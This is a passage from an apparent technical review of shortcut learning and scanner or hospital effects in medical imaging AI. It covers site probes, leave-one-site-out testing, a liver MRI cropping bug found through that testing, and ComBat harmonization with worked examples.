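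The sequence affects the whole image and is easy to recognize, so these results may not hold for disease. Luu and Tuchinov could not test that, because the datasets had few disease labels in common. They did test predicting sex in ten datasets, where part of the failure was a simple shift between datasets. Subtracting each dataset's mean raised the accuracy of the simple statistics from 0.51 to 0.61.

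### Encoding is not the same as use

A successful probe shows that the embedding contains information about the site, but a disease classifier may not use it. Suppose the classifier is linear and its score is $v \cdot z$, where $v$ holds its weights. If moving a patient from hospital A to hospital B shifts the embedding $z$ by $\delta$, the score changes by $v \cdot \delta$. A probe can identify the site whenever $\delta$ is large compared with the differences between patients, even if $v \cdot \delta$ is zero.

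The training data largely determine whether a classifier's score depends on the hospital, because recognizing the hospital helps predict illness only when hospitals have different shares of ill patients. If the shares are equal, training does little to make the score depend on the hospital, though a probe could identify the hospital from the representation just as easily.

The probe can also be misleading in itself, because a flexible classifier may memorize the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into an embedding. Their probes predicted the word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing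 each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform about equally well on the real task. But the neural network could memorize arbitrary tags almost as well, so its 97.3 percent is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

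In medical imaging, the equivalent risk is that a probe memorizes which hospital each patient came from. This can happen when slices or patches from one patient appear in both the training and the test group. A control task would assign each patient a random label and test whether the probe can predict it from that patient's other images. Keeping all of a patient's images in one group removes the problem. Rahbar used one embedding per person, so memorizing patients can't explain those site scores.

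### Race in chest X-rays

An earlier debate about patients' race concerned the difference between encoding an attribute and using it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally consider impossible. On chest X-rays from datasets not used in training, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. The networks still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

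Like Rahbar's shrunken brain scans, this result shows that the images contain the information. But the networks were trained to predict race, so it does not show whether a model trained to find pneumonia would use that information. The finding also may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. Those models also generalized poorly to other institutions and seemed to rely on known confounders.

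### Changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested whether a model uses the information it encodes by changing the encoding and observing the effect on predictions. They started with a network that detects effusion, or fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays, and added a second output that predicts the patient's age. During training, they rewarded or penalized the shared part of the network for representing age. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, producing 125 models whose encoding of age ranged from strong to weak.

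For each model they froze the features, trained a probe to predict age, and measured how much the model's error rates varied with age. If the model uses age as a shortcut, stronger encoding should go with more unequal error rates. Brown and colleagues also built one training set with a larger age gap between patients with and without effusion, and another with almost no gap. They ran the test on two more tasks, an enlarged heart on X-rays and acne in photographs. In this table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with less equal performance:

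| Task and attribute | Correlation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.22 | yes |
| Effusion and age, larger age gap | 0.67 | yes |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | −0.12 | no |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 | yes |
| Acne and age | 0.18 | no |

The most telling comparison is among models that encoded age about equally well, with probes predicting it to within 8.5 to 9.5 years on average. Probe accuracy could not have distinguished the models trained on balanced data, whose error rates changed by about 1.6 percent per decade of age, from those trained with the larger age gap, whose error rates changed by 47 percent per decade.

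The acne result is less convincing. Brown and colleagues conclude that the acne model performed unequally across ages for a reason other than a shortcut, but its correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they treat as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. With roughly a hundred models in each analysis, that difference could easily be chance. The test also detects whether a shortcut is present without measuring how much it matters, and it is unreliable if the training settings don't vary the encoding widely.

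Other work does find that encoding matters. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* links the encoding of age, race and sex to fairness gaps across several types of image. Grisi and colleagues found a similar link for hospitals. They trained linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings of their 20 pathology models, increasing the correlation between hospital and tissue class in the training data from none to complete. Models with a higher median margin lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. These rank correlations were weaker at hospitals absent from training, at 0.64 to 0.85.

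These results are compatible with Brown's. Grisi and colleagues exposed every model to the same imbalance, so the models that encoded the hospital more strongly were more vulnerable to it. Brown and colleagues changed the imbalance, and models with equally strong encoding behaved differently. A site probe can therefore help someone choose between foundation models, but predicting whether a classifier will rely on the shortcut also requires knowing how unevenly the diagnosis is spread across the training sites. For a frozen model, Grisi's test also takes much less compute, because it needs only new linear classifiers on saved embeddings, while Brown's requires retraining the network many times.

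## Testing on a scanner or hospital left out of training

Recognizing the hospital an image came from can help a disease model only at hospitals that supplied training images. In leave-one-site-out testing, researchers train a model on images from every hospital but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. Pooled cross-validation, the more common method, also tests on new patients but takes training data from every hospital. A model that relies on recognizing the hospital should do well in the pooled test and worse at a hospital left out of training, so it is useful to run both tests and compare the results.

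### Setting up the comparison

The work starts with a count of diagnoses at each site, before anyone trains a model. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, used 460 MRI examinations from three scanners. Their models estimate how far scarring of the liver has progressed, from stage 1 to stage 4, which is cirrhosis. The three scanners had quite different patients:

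| Scanner | Examinations | Stage 1 | Stage 4 (cirrhosis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Philips, 3 tesla) | 157 | 55 (35%) | 60 (38%) |
| B1 (Siemens, 3 tesla) | 230 | 39 (17%) | 140 (61%) |
| B2 (Siemens, 1.5 tesla) | 73 | 5 (7%) | 38 (52%) |

Given these counts, a shortcut model that recognized only the scanner would have a pooled AUC of about 0.61 for cirrhosis and 0.66 for substantial fibrosis (stage 2 or higher). The AUC for substantial fibrosis on scanner B2 is unreliable because only five of that scanner's patients don't have the condition, so each of them determines a fifth of the AUC.

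The diagnosis may also correlate with something less obvious than the name of the scanner. *Detection of Confounders and Potential Confounders in Computed Tomography Lung Datasets* (Fetisov, Goldgof and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for such factors in each scan's metadata (the settings and other details stored with it). In two CT datasets, controlling for the factors it flagged raised accuracy by 5 to 15 percent.

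Another check is to train a classifier on the metadata alone. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) does this for a well-known set of children's chest X-rays, using image dimensions, file size and compression details but no pixels. In cross-validation within the training images, the classifier detected pneumonia with a balanced accuracy of 0.992. On the official test images it scored 0.496, about chance level. Evidently, the training images for the two diagnoses had been processed differently. Merging the official sets and splitting them again at random puts the same file differences on both sides, which hides the drop in accuracy.

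All images of one patient should go on the same side of the training-test split, and every step that learns from data, including feature selection, should use only the training sites. The critical review *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026) cites an experiment on ten public datasets in which selecting features before splitting the patients raised the AUC by up to 0.15.

Researchers should also choose their main measure before they see any results, because results from several sites, labels and models can be averaged in many ways. Pritha's group compared a neural network, a radiomics model and a combination of the two. Averaged over the six pairs of scanner and label, the combination scored higher than the network, 0.651 to 0.627. Without the pair that depends on five patients, the network scored higher, 0.639 to 0.628. Pritha and colleagues had already committed to a different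 measure, so neither average determined which model they judged better.

The two tests train on different amounts of data. Fivefold cross-validation on the liver data trains on about 368 examinations. Leaving out scanner B1 reduces that to 230, so part of any drop in performance there could come from fewer examples. Leaving out B2 raises it to 387.

### Counting only pairs from the same site

The main measure in the liver study was a C-index that compares patients only with others from the same scanner:

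$$C_w = \frac{\sum_{s} \sum_{(i,j) \in P_s} \left( \mathbf{1}[r_i > r_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[r_i = r_j] \right)}{\sum_{s} |P_s|}$$

Here $r_i$ is the risk that the model predicts for patient $i$, and $P_s$ is the set of pairs at site $s$ in which patient $i$ has a more advanced stage than patient $j$. The bracket gives one point if the model ranks the pair correctly and half a point for a tie, so $C_w$ is the share of same-site pairs in the right order. The hospital detector from the introductory example, which had a pooled AUC of 0.77, would have a $C_w$ of exactly 0.5.

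Large sites dominate this measure because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of patients. Scanner B1 has half of the liver patients but about 60 percent of the pairs, while B2 has 16 percent of the patients and about 6 percent of the pairs. A model could fail completely on B2 with little effect on the total, so each site's score matters too.

The choice between pooled and same-site scoring can change which method scores best. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) compares ways of flagging MRI scans on which software has outlined an organ badly. For the prostate, one radiomics method looked better in the pooled comparison and worse within sites. Pooled scoring is useful for deciding which scans from several hospitals to check first, but it is poor evidence of whether a method can find the bad outlines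 at one hospital.

*Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) examines a more extreme case, a collection of skull images from many studies in which specimens from the same study often had the same label. A classifier given only the study each specimen came from was nearly perfect on those studies, but near chance at telling apart specimens within a study. A neural network and a standard method based on 94 points on the skull also did better on those studies than within studies, which suggests that the problem came from how the collection was put together and not from deep learning. The network had still learned something about skulls, since its AUC within studies was 0.729, compared with 0.610 for the standard method.

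### Pneumonia, COVID-19 and tissue slides

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018) made this problem widely known. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only about 1 percent at the other two institutions. On the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

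A network trained on those two sources scored 0.931 on new patients from them and 0.815 at Indiana. Networks could also identify the source of more than 99.9 percent of the images. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the gap, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well at Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one as at the other, the network's score rose at the training hospitals but not at Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the drop alone, because the hospitals and scanners were the same in every training set.

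Many early COVID-19 datasets combined X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so knowing the source was almost enough to know the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt models trained on such data and found that they looked accurate but failed at new hospitals. HealthExec reports that the models performed far better on data from a single source than across institutions. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers advised that each institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.

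In pathology, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tissue slides. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures*, they showed that networks could recognize which institution had submitted a slide, even after standard colour correction. This inflated the accuracy of predictions of survival, mutations and tumour stage when the same institutions supplied both training and test slides. They proposed splitting the data so that each institution's slides are all in either the training set or the test set, while balancing outcomes between the two.

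*Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, a newer experiment on the same collection, tested three networks that distinguish two kinds of lung cancer. It deliberately added slides of only one kind from a hospital to the training data. The networks then made almost no errors on that kind there, but more errors on the other kind. If they had learned only what the cancers look like, the extra slides should not have made them worse at recognizing either. They seem to have associated the hospital with the only label they had seen there.

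### How empty images came to predict cirrhosis

The liver study shows that leaving out a site can also uncover a plain programming error. Pritha and colleagues trained a neural network on one contrast-enhanced series of each MRI examination, and a random forest on 198 radiomic features from up to seven series. They had been testing the forest with pooled cross-validation. When they left out scanner B2, its AUC on B2 collapsed:

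| Forest tested on B2 | Pooled | B2 left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | 0.726 | 0.171 |
| Substantial fibrosis | 0.865 | 0.200 |

A model that can no longer tell the two groups apart should have an AUC of around 0.5. An AUC of 0.171 means that in about 83 percent of pairs of one patient with cirrhosis and one without, the forest ranked the patient without cirrhosis as more likely to have it. The forest must have learned a rule that was backwards on B2. A lack of training data can't be the reason, since leaving out B2 gave the forest slightly more examinations to learn from.

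The researchers traced the problem to the step that crops the image around the liver. Their program positioned the crop from a corner in physical coordinates, and for some image orientations this put it outside the liver. In 115 of the 460 examinations the crop contained no liver at all, and 189 of the 198 features defaulted to zero. The empty crops were distributed like this:

| Scanner | Empty crops | Of these, with cirrhosis | Cirrhosis among all patients |
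|---|---|---|---|
| A and B1 | 93 of 387 | 74 (80%) | 52% |
| B2 | 22 of 73 | 0 (0%) | 52% |

A row of zeros from an empty crop was a sign of cirrhosis on A and B1, but a sign of no cirrhosis on B2. Relying on this sign alone would be enough to explain the collapse. A model that did so would give every patient with an empty crop a high score and everyone else the same low one. On B2, all 38 patients with cirrhosis would get the low score. Of the 35 without it, 22 would get the high score and the other 13 would tie with the patients who have cirrhosis. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 6.5 divided by 35, or 0.19, close to the forest's 0.171.

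Pooled testing hid the error because each training set contained about 18 of B2's 22 empty crops, all from patients without cirrhosis, so the forest could learn an exception for that scanner. It could probably tell B2's empty crops from those on A or B1 by the nine features that did not default to zero, which used voxel counts or raw brightness. These tend to differ between scanners. On B2, the reversed rule alone has an AUC of 0.81, so the error may well have improved the pooled score. After the researchers fixed the crop, the pooled AUC for cirrhosis fell from 0.726 to 0.568. The AUC with B2 left out of training rose from 0.171 to 0.519, still barely better than guessing.

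The misleading 0.726 already came from comparing B2 patients only with one another. Comparing patients only within a site stops a model from raising its score by sorting patients by site, but the model can still apply a special rule at each site. Only leaving a site out of training prevents the model from learning a rule for that site.

To see whether pooled testing would miss other errors, Pritha and colleagues deliberately damaged the repaired features. They set features to zero or shifted them in 10, 25 or 50 percent of one scanner's examinations, chosen at random or favouring patients with cirrhosis. Across all 24 variants, the pooled C-index changed by at most 0.013, while the C-index with the damaged scanner left out fell by as much as 0.090. But the latter changed by less than 0.005 when the damage affected a random 10 percent of examinations, so leaving out the scanner was not a sensitive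 test either.

### Results after the repair

With the crop fixed, the researchers compared their models using the same-scanner C-index:

| Model | Pooled | Scanner left out |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.750 | 0.646 |
| Radiomic forest | 0.723 | 0.561 |
| Average of the two | 0.754 | 0.625 |

The pooled test alone gave no good reason to prefer the network to the forest. The difference between them was small enough to be due to chance, and averaging the two looked best. On left-out scanners, the forest was clearly worse than the network.

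The network also did not lead on every scanner. On scanner A it scored 0.578, while a simple classifier using embeddings from DINOv2, the network trained on ordinary images, scored 0.625. Scanner B2 is a questionable test of the network because the researchers had used that scanner to check earlier versions. For cirrhosis on B2, the network did better with the scanner left out of training (an AUC of 0.717) than in pooled testing (0.587). Dropping B2 from the comparison did not change the conclusions, as expected given its small share of the pairs.

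A model can rank patients fairly well at a new site and still be useless for deciding who has the disease. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the network was no more accurate on any left-out scanner than labelling every patient free of cirrhosis. On B1, where most patients had cirrhosis, its accuracy was 39 percent. Choosing the cut-off with B1's labels raised this to 74 percent, but that figure is somewhat optimistic because the same patients were used to set the cut-off and to test it.

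The same thing can happen with a radiomics model for PET scans. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* describes one that predicts where head and neck cancers return after repeat radiotherapy. Its balanced accuracy was 84.5 percent in the original report and 70 percent in an independent group of patients. Adjusting the cut-off raised it to 78 percent, recovering about half of the loss. If a study reports only an AUC or a C-index at a new hospital, readers can't tell whether the original cut-off still works there.

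### Does removing scanner information help?

The liver data also provide a check on the site probes from the previous section. Pritha and colleagues trained a forest to identify the scanner from each representation, with an AUC of 0.995 for the radiomic features, 0.998 for DINOv2 and 0.935 for their own network. Harmonization did not lower the AUC for the radiomic features, which was 1.000 after the researchers gave each feature the same mean and spread on every scanner, and 0.999 after ComBat. A forest can presumably still recognize a scanner from the shape of the distributions or from how the features vary together.

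Representations from which the scanner was easier to predict did not reliably do worse on a new scanner. Across 13 combinations of representation and model, the rank correlation between scanner AUC and the C-index on left-out scanners was −0.37, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence of no link, because 13 points are few and many are variants of the same features. Comparing two classifiers on the same ComBat-adjusted features is more informative. A forest scored 0.584 and a logistic regression 0.643, so the choice of classifier made a noticeable difference even though the scanner information was identical. Grisi and colleagues found a strong link among pathology models, but they deliberately made the hospital correlate with the diagnosis, and their measure compared hospital and tissue directly.

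The researchers then tried three changes to the network that they had planned in advance:

| Version of the network | Scanner AUC | C-index, scanner left out |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.935 | 0.646 |
| Two additional MRI series as input | 0.882 | 0.562 |
| Random changes to brightness, blur and noise in training | 0.928 | 0.609 |
| Penalty for recognizing the scanner | 0.857 | 0.640 |

None of them helped. The additional series made the network significantly worse, and the penalty reduced the scanner information most but did not improve the score. As a theoretical reason, the researchers note that when sites have different shares of each disease stage, making their representations similar cannot guarantee that a model will transfer. If scanner B1's patients are sicker, its embeddings should differ on average, and a penalty that removes this difference may also remove some information about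 the disease. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* raises a similar objection, that forcing a model to ignore the site may remove a shortcut, a legitimate difference between sites, or both.

A more elaborate combination of the network with a radiomics model reached 0.680. The researchers chose the radiomics model by leaving out each of the two training scanners in turn, and they used no labels from the test scanner. But they designed this combination after seeing the main results, and its lead of 0.034 over the network could be due to chance.

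Labels from the new scanner did help. Adding 40 labelled examinations from scanner A to the training data raised the forest's AUC for substantial fibrosis on the rest of A's patients from 0.566 to 0.773. On B2 the gain for cirrhosis was much smaller, from 0.533 to 0.595. A hospital that wants to use such a model may gain more from labelling a few dozen of its own scans than from trying to make the model insensitive to the scanner, though this result comes from one dataset and the weaker of the two models.

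### The same comparison on tissue slides

Pritha and colleagues repeated the comparison on 25,853 image patches from lymph node slides of 51 patients at four hospitals. They trained a logistic regression to detect tumour from the frozen embeddings of DINOv2 and two pathology models, Phikon and Phikon-v2.

| AUC | DINOv2 | Phikon | Phikon-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, random split of patches | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
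| Tumour, new patients from the same hospitals | 0.849 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| Tumour, hospital left out | 0.877 | 0.977 | 0.957 |
| Tumour, hospital left out, after standardizing each hospital | 0.872 | 0.929 | 0.925 |
| Identifying the hospital | 0.978 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

For DINOv2, almost all of the inflation in its score came from having patches of the same patient in training and test. Once the patients were separated, leaving out a hospital did not lower the score further. A large drop under a stricter test therefore does not necessarily come from differences between hospitals.

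The pathology models transferred well even though they identified the hospital almost perfectly. For about nine in ten patches, the most similar patch in the embedding came from the same slide, compared with half for DINOv2. The pathology models seem to have transferred well because tumour shifts their embeddings in a similar direction in different patients. Ranking one patient's patches by the average difference between tumour and normal patches on another patient's slide gave an AUC of 0.842 with Phikon and 0.608 with DINOv2. This fits Luu and Tuchinov's account of brain scans, in which transfer depended on whether datasets encoded the same content along the same direction.

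Standardizing each hospital's embeddings removed everything the logistic regression could use to identify the hospital, but lowered the tumour AUC on new hospitals for both pathology models. Four hospitals are a small sample, and one contributed only two patients.

The liver results have other limits besides the earlier use of B2. The software that outlined the livers was trained on images from all three scanners, so no scanner was new to the whole pipeline. The harmonization methods also used unlabelled scans from the left-out scanner, which a hospital would have to collect before it could score its first patient. The researchers have not yet tested any of their conclusions on an outside group of patients.

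### Scoring a model by its worst hospital

An average over sites can hide a failure at one of them, so some researchers report the lowest score instead. In *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff (2026) trained models on 338 patients from the public lung collection of Aerts and colleagues. They tested each model on 84 other patients from that collection and 211 from a second one, and kept the lower of the two AUCs.

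The study compared two kinds of radiomic features with three foundation models, and combined them with seven types of classifier and, for the foundation models, different image regions. With the most extreme configurations excluded, the AUC fell from the first collection to the second by an average of 0.08 for tumour stage, 0.07 for two-year survival, 0.06 for tumour volume and 0.05 for tumour type. These drops are modest compared with the liver study's, but individual models varied widely.

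Other choices often mattered more than the choice between radiomics and a foundation model. For survival, switching from the worst classifier to the best changed the lower AUC by 0.13 on average, while switching the features changed it by 0.11. For stage, the choice of image region had the largest effect, 0.18. Radiomic features predicted well whether a tumour was large, but Neukirch and colleagues point out that this was partly circular, because the label and the features came from the same outline.

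The lower of two scores is a sensible guide, but chance errors pull it down, especially when one test group has only 84 patients. Choosing the best of many models by this score also means the second collection is no longer an independent test, so the chosen model needs to be tested on a third group of patients.

Testing at more sites makes the worst score more informative. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes a competition to outline brain tumours in which the organizers could send the programs to hospitals instead of gathering all the scans in one place. Results from 32 institutions were good on average, but the average concealed failures in the worst cases.

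Some models do pass. AuntMinnieEurope's *Making data speak the same language* describes a foundation model trained on 20,000 abdominal CT scans with their radiology reports and diagnostic codes. Its performance held up at four outside sites, one of which used only Canon scanners, which were absent from the training data. This is a harder test than most models face, but the article is a trade-press report and gives little detail on how large the differences were.

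### How often published studies test elsewhere

Most radiomics studies never run an external test. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* brings together two recent samples of the literature, in which 121 of 149 papers (81 percent) and 93 of 117 papers (79 percent) had no external validation. Shea, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026) looked at more than 30 prostate cancer studies published since a well-known MRI competition and found none that had tested its algorithm on images from an outside institution (*Real-world assessment of a deep learning neural network algorithm for prostate cancer*).

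Published external results probably make models look better than they are. Only 1 of the 149 papers reported a negative result, so researchers whose model fails at another hospital may not publish it, or may adjust it until it passes. Even so, 70 of 86 deep-learning programs in radiology lost at least some performance on external data, according to an analysis the review cites. Of the 149 papers, 44 percent did not compare radiomics with any other method, which would have been the simplest way to discover that a model only measures tumour volume.

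The best known of several checklists meant to improve this is the Radiomics Quality Score, which awards points for good practice. According to the same review, one assessment of 1,574 publications found that they earned a median of 31 percent of the available points and that scores rose over time. Another assessment found an average of 26 percent, and only about 7 percent of its ratings reached half the maximum.

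*Radiomics Quality Score 2.0* (2025) adds fairness, explainability, quality control and harmonization to the original criteria. It also introduces nine readiness levels, modelled on the ones engineers use for new technology, to show how far research has progressed toward clinical use. A high score is evidence of careful work, but it can't replace an external test, because a study could meet many of the criteria, report everything openly, and still have a model that fails at another hospital.

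### What a left-out hospital cannot show

Testing at a site left out of training doesn't detect a shortcut that works at every site. Kina and Petersen's network relied on the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Most hospitals treat the condition that way, so the network would probably do well at a hospital left out of training and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. The signature that tracked tumour volume also held up in external patients, because large tumours mean a worse prognosis everywhere. In the liver study, the shortcut in the empty crops was detectable only because the crops indicated opposite diagnoses on different scanners. If they had indicated cirrhosis on B2 as well, leaving B2 out would have made the forest look better than it was.

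A drop in performance is also ambiguous, because the new hospital may have patients who are harder to tell apart. Suppose a model ranks 95 percent of pairs correctly when one patient has stage 1 and the other stage 4, but only 60 percent when they are one stage apart. At a hospital where half of the pairs are of each kind, its C-index is 0.775. At another, where only a tenth of the pairs are stage 1 and stage 4 and the rest are one stage apart, it is 0.635, even if the model and scanner are the same. Hospitals can also differ in how their doctors define a diagnosis, in which case a model may score lower because its predictions don't match the new labels.

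Comparing patients of similar age and disease stage removes some of this ambiguity. Training and testing a separate model entirely at the new hospital also helps, because if that model scores poorly too, the cases there may simply be difficult. Rescanning the same people, as Wennmann and colleagues did, gives clearer evidence than either approach.

Finally, results from one outside hospital are weak evidence of how a model will perform at others. *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators for semi-supervised breast cancer patch classification* reports that two methods lost between 0.08 and 0.11 in AUC on slides from an outside institution, but the figures come from 22 patients. The researchers decline to claim that the better method would also be better at another site, and they suggest leaving out each of at least four sources in turn. Even that test would include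 only hospitals willing to share data, which may have newer scanners and more consistent protocols than the hospitals where the model would be used.

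## Removing scanner differences by harmonization

Testing on a left-out hospital measures how much performance a model loses at a new site. Harmonization is meant to prevent that loss by removing differences caused by the site from images or features. Researchers can alter the images before computing features, correct the features afterward, or train a network so that its embeddings depend less on the site. ComBat, the method radiomics studies use most, corrects the computed features.

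ComBat comes from genetics. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, and samples processed in separate batches give systematically different readings. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published ComBat in 2007 to correct these batch effects. In 2018, Fortin and colleagues used it on measurements of the brain's cortex from several MRI sites, and Orlhac and colleagues used it on radiomic features from PET scans. The name is short for "combining batches", as Ibrahim, Refaee and colleagues (2021) explain in *The application of a workflow integrating the variable reproducibility and harmonizability*. In imaging, a batch is usually a scanner, a hospital or a group of scans with the same settings.

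### The ComBat model

ComBat assumes that a feature's value for patient $j$ at site $i$ is

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta X_{ij} + \gamma_i + \delta_i\,\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall mean. $X_{ij}$ holds the covariates, which are patient characteristics whose effects the researcher wants to keep, such as age or diagnosis, and $\beta$ holds the size of those effects. The site adds a shift $\gamma_i$ to every patient and multiplies the random noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$ by $\delta_i$. After estimating all of these, ComBat replaces each value with

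$$y_{ij}^{\text{ComBat}} = \frac{y_{ij} - \hat\alpha - \hat\beta X_{ij} - \gamma_i^*}{\delta_i^*} + \hat\alpha + \hat\beta X_{ij}.$$

ComBat subtracts the value expected from the patient's covariates and the site's shift, rescales what is left, and adds the expected value back. If the covariates omit a real difference between hospitals, ComBat treats that difference as a site effect. For example, if one hospital treats sicker patients and the researcher does not include severity as a covariate, ComBat removes part of the effect of severity along with the effect of the scanner.

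The asterisks mark estimates that borrow information from other features. At a site with five patients, one unusual tumour could badly distort a feature's estimated shift. ComBat therefore puts all features on a common scale and assumes that a site's shifts across features follow one normal distribution (and its noise variances an inverse gamma distribution). It estimates these distributions from the data, an approach known as empirical Bayes, and pulls each feature's shift toward the site's average:

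$$\gamma^* = \frac{n\tau^2\,\hat\gamma + \sigma^2\,\bar\gamma}{n\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients at the site, $\hat\gamma$ the shift measured in this feature, $\bar\gamma$ the average shift over all features, $\tau^2$ the variance of the shifts and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Say that the noise variance is 1 and that a site's shifts average 0.5 with a variance of 0.2. A feature with a measured shift of 1.5 then gets an estimate of 1.0 if the site has five patients, and 1.41 if it has fifty.

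This pooling makes more sense for genes than for radiomic features. A microarray measures every gene the same way, but each radiomic feature has its own formula, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the batch effect may differ between features. A sharper kernel, for example, can raise contrast a great deal while barely changing mean brightness. At a small site, ComBat would pull its estimates of these two effects toward an average that fits neither feature.

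### When site and disease go together

Suppose that a disease raises a feature by 10 and scanner A raises it by another 5. Scanners A and B have equal numbers of patients, but 80 percent of A's patients have the disease and only 20 percent of B's do. Ignoring noise, and counting a healthy patient on B as 0, the values are:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 15 | 10 | 14 |
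| Healthy | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| All patients | 13 | 2 | |

The raw difference between diseased and healthy patients is 13, larger than the true effect of 10, because most diseased patients were imaged on the scanner that adds 5.

Aligning the scanners by subtracting each one's mean treats the whole gap of 11 between them as error, although only 5 of it is. Diseased patients end up at 2 on A and 8 on B, and healthy patients at −8 and −2. Across both scanners, diseased patients average 3.2 and healthy patients −3.2, so the difference between them is now only 6.4. The alignment also reverses the scanner effect and makes it slightly larger, since patients on B now measure 6 higher than patients in the same condition on A.

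With disease as a covariate, ComBat compares diseased patients with diseased patients and healthy with healthy. It estimates the scanner's shift as 5 and recovers the true difference of 10. How much the covariate matters depends on how unevenly the disease is spread:

| Diseased on A and on B | Raw difference | Means aligned, no covariate | Disease as a covariate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
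| 80% and 20% | 13 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 95% and 5% | 14.5 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 100% and 0% | 15 | 0 | cannot be estimated |

The values in the aligned column do not depend on the size of the scanner effect. If scanner A added nothing, the raw difference in the second row would be 10, which is correct, but aligning the means would still reduce it to 6.4. Harmonization can therefore introduce error into data that had no scanner effect.

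In the last row, everyone on A has the disease and nobody on B does. The difference of 15 could be 10 from the disease and 5 from the scanner, or all 15 from either one. The data fit each of these equally well, so no statistical method can separate the two effects. The researcher needs other evidence, such as healthy patients from A or the same people scanned on both machines. Many early COVID-19 datasets were close to this situation.

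### The new patient's diagnosis

Using disease as a covariate causes a problem when the model is meant to predict that disease, because nobody knows a new patient's status. This doesn't matter if the scanners differ only in their shift, because the covariate term then cancels out of the formula and the correction is to subtract 5 from every scan on A.

If the noise also differs, the term no longer cancels. If $\delta$ is 2 on scanner A and a patient there has a value of 15, entering the patient as diseased gives an adjusted value of (15 − 10 − 5)/2 + 10 = 10. Entering the same patient as healthy gives (15 − 0 − 5)/2 + 0 = 5. Half of the disease effect now comes from the label rather than the scan. Harmonizing the test patients with their true diagnoses therefore puts part of the answer into the features, and the test score will be too high.

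Even without covariates, ComBat should learn its corrections from the training patients alone, like any other step that learns from data. A scanner that was not in the training data therefore has no estimated shift or scale. A hospital can collect unlabelled scans on the new scanner and align their mean with the training data, but this assumes a similar mix of patients. Suppose a feature is 0 in healthy patients and 10 in diseased ones, and the new scanner does not change it. If half of the patients at the reference hospital have the disease but only 20 percent of those on the new scanner do, the means are 5 and 2. Aligning them adds 3 to every new patient's value, so healthy patients look more diseased. Scanning a phantom or a few volunteers on both machines measures the scanner's effect separately from the patient mix, though a phantom's features may not respond to a scanner as a tumour's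 do.

### Choosing the batch

The user has to specify which scans ComBat should treat as a group. Users often group scans by manufacturer, but kernel, slice thickness and magnet strength may matter more. Correcting for all of them splits the patients into small groups or requires many corrections in a row.

In November 2026 Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to make this choice from the data, in *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization*. Their program, ParsiComBat, ranks the settings recorded with each image by how strongly the features differ between them. When two settings carry much the same information, it drops the lower-ranked one. It then tries ComBat on every ordered sequence of up to three of the top settings and scores each result with

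$$E = 0.9\,B + 0.1\,S$$

where $B$ measures how much of the batch effect the correction removed and $S$ how well the correlations between features survived. If no sequence scores above 0.60, the program leaves the features alone.

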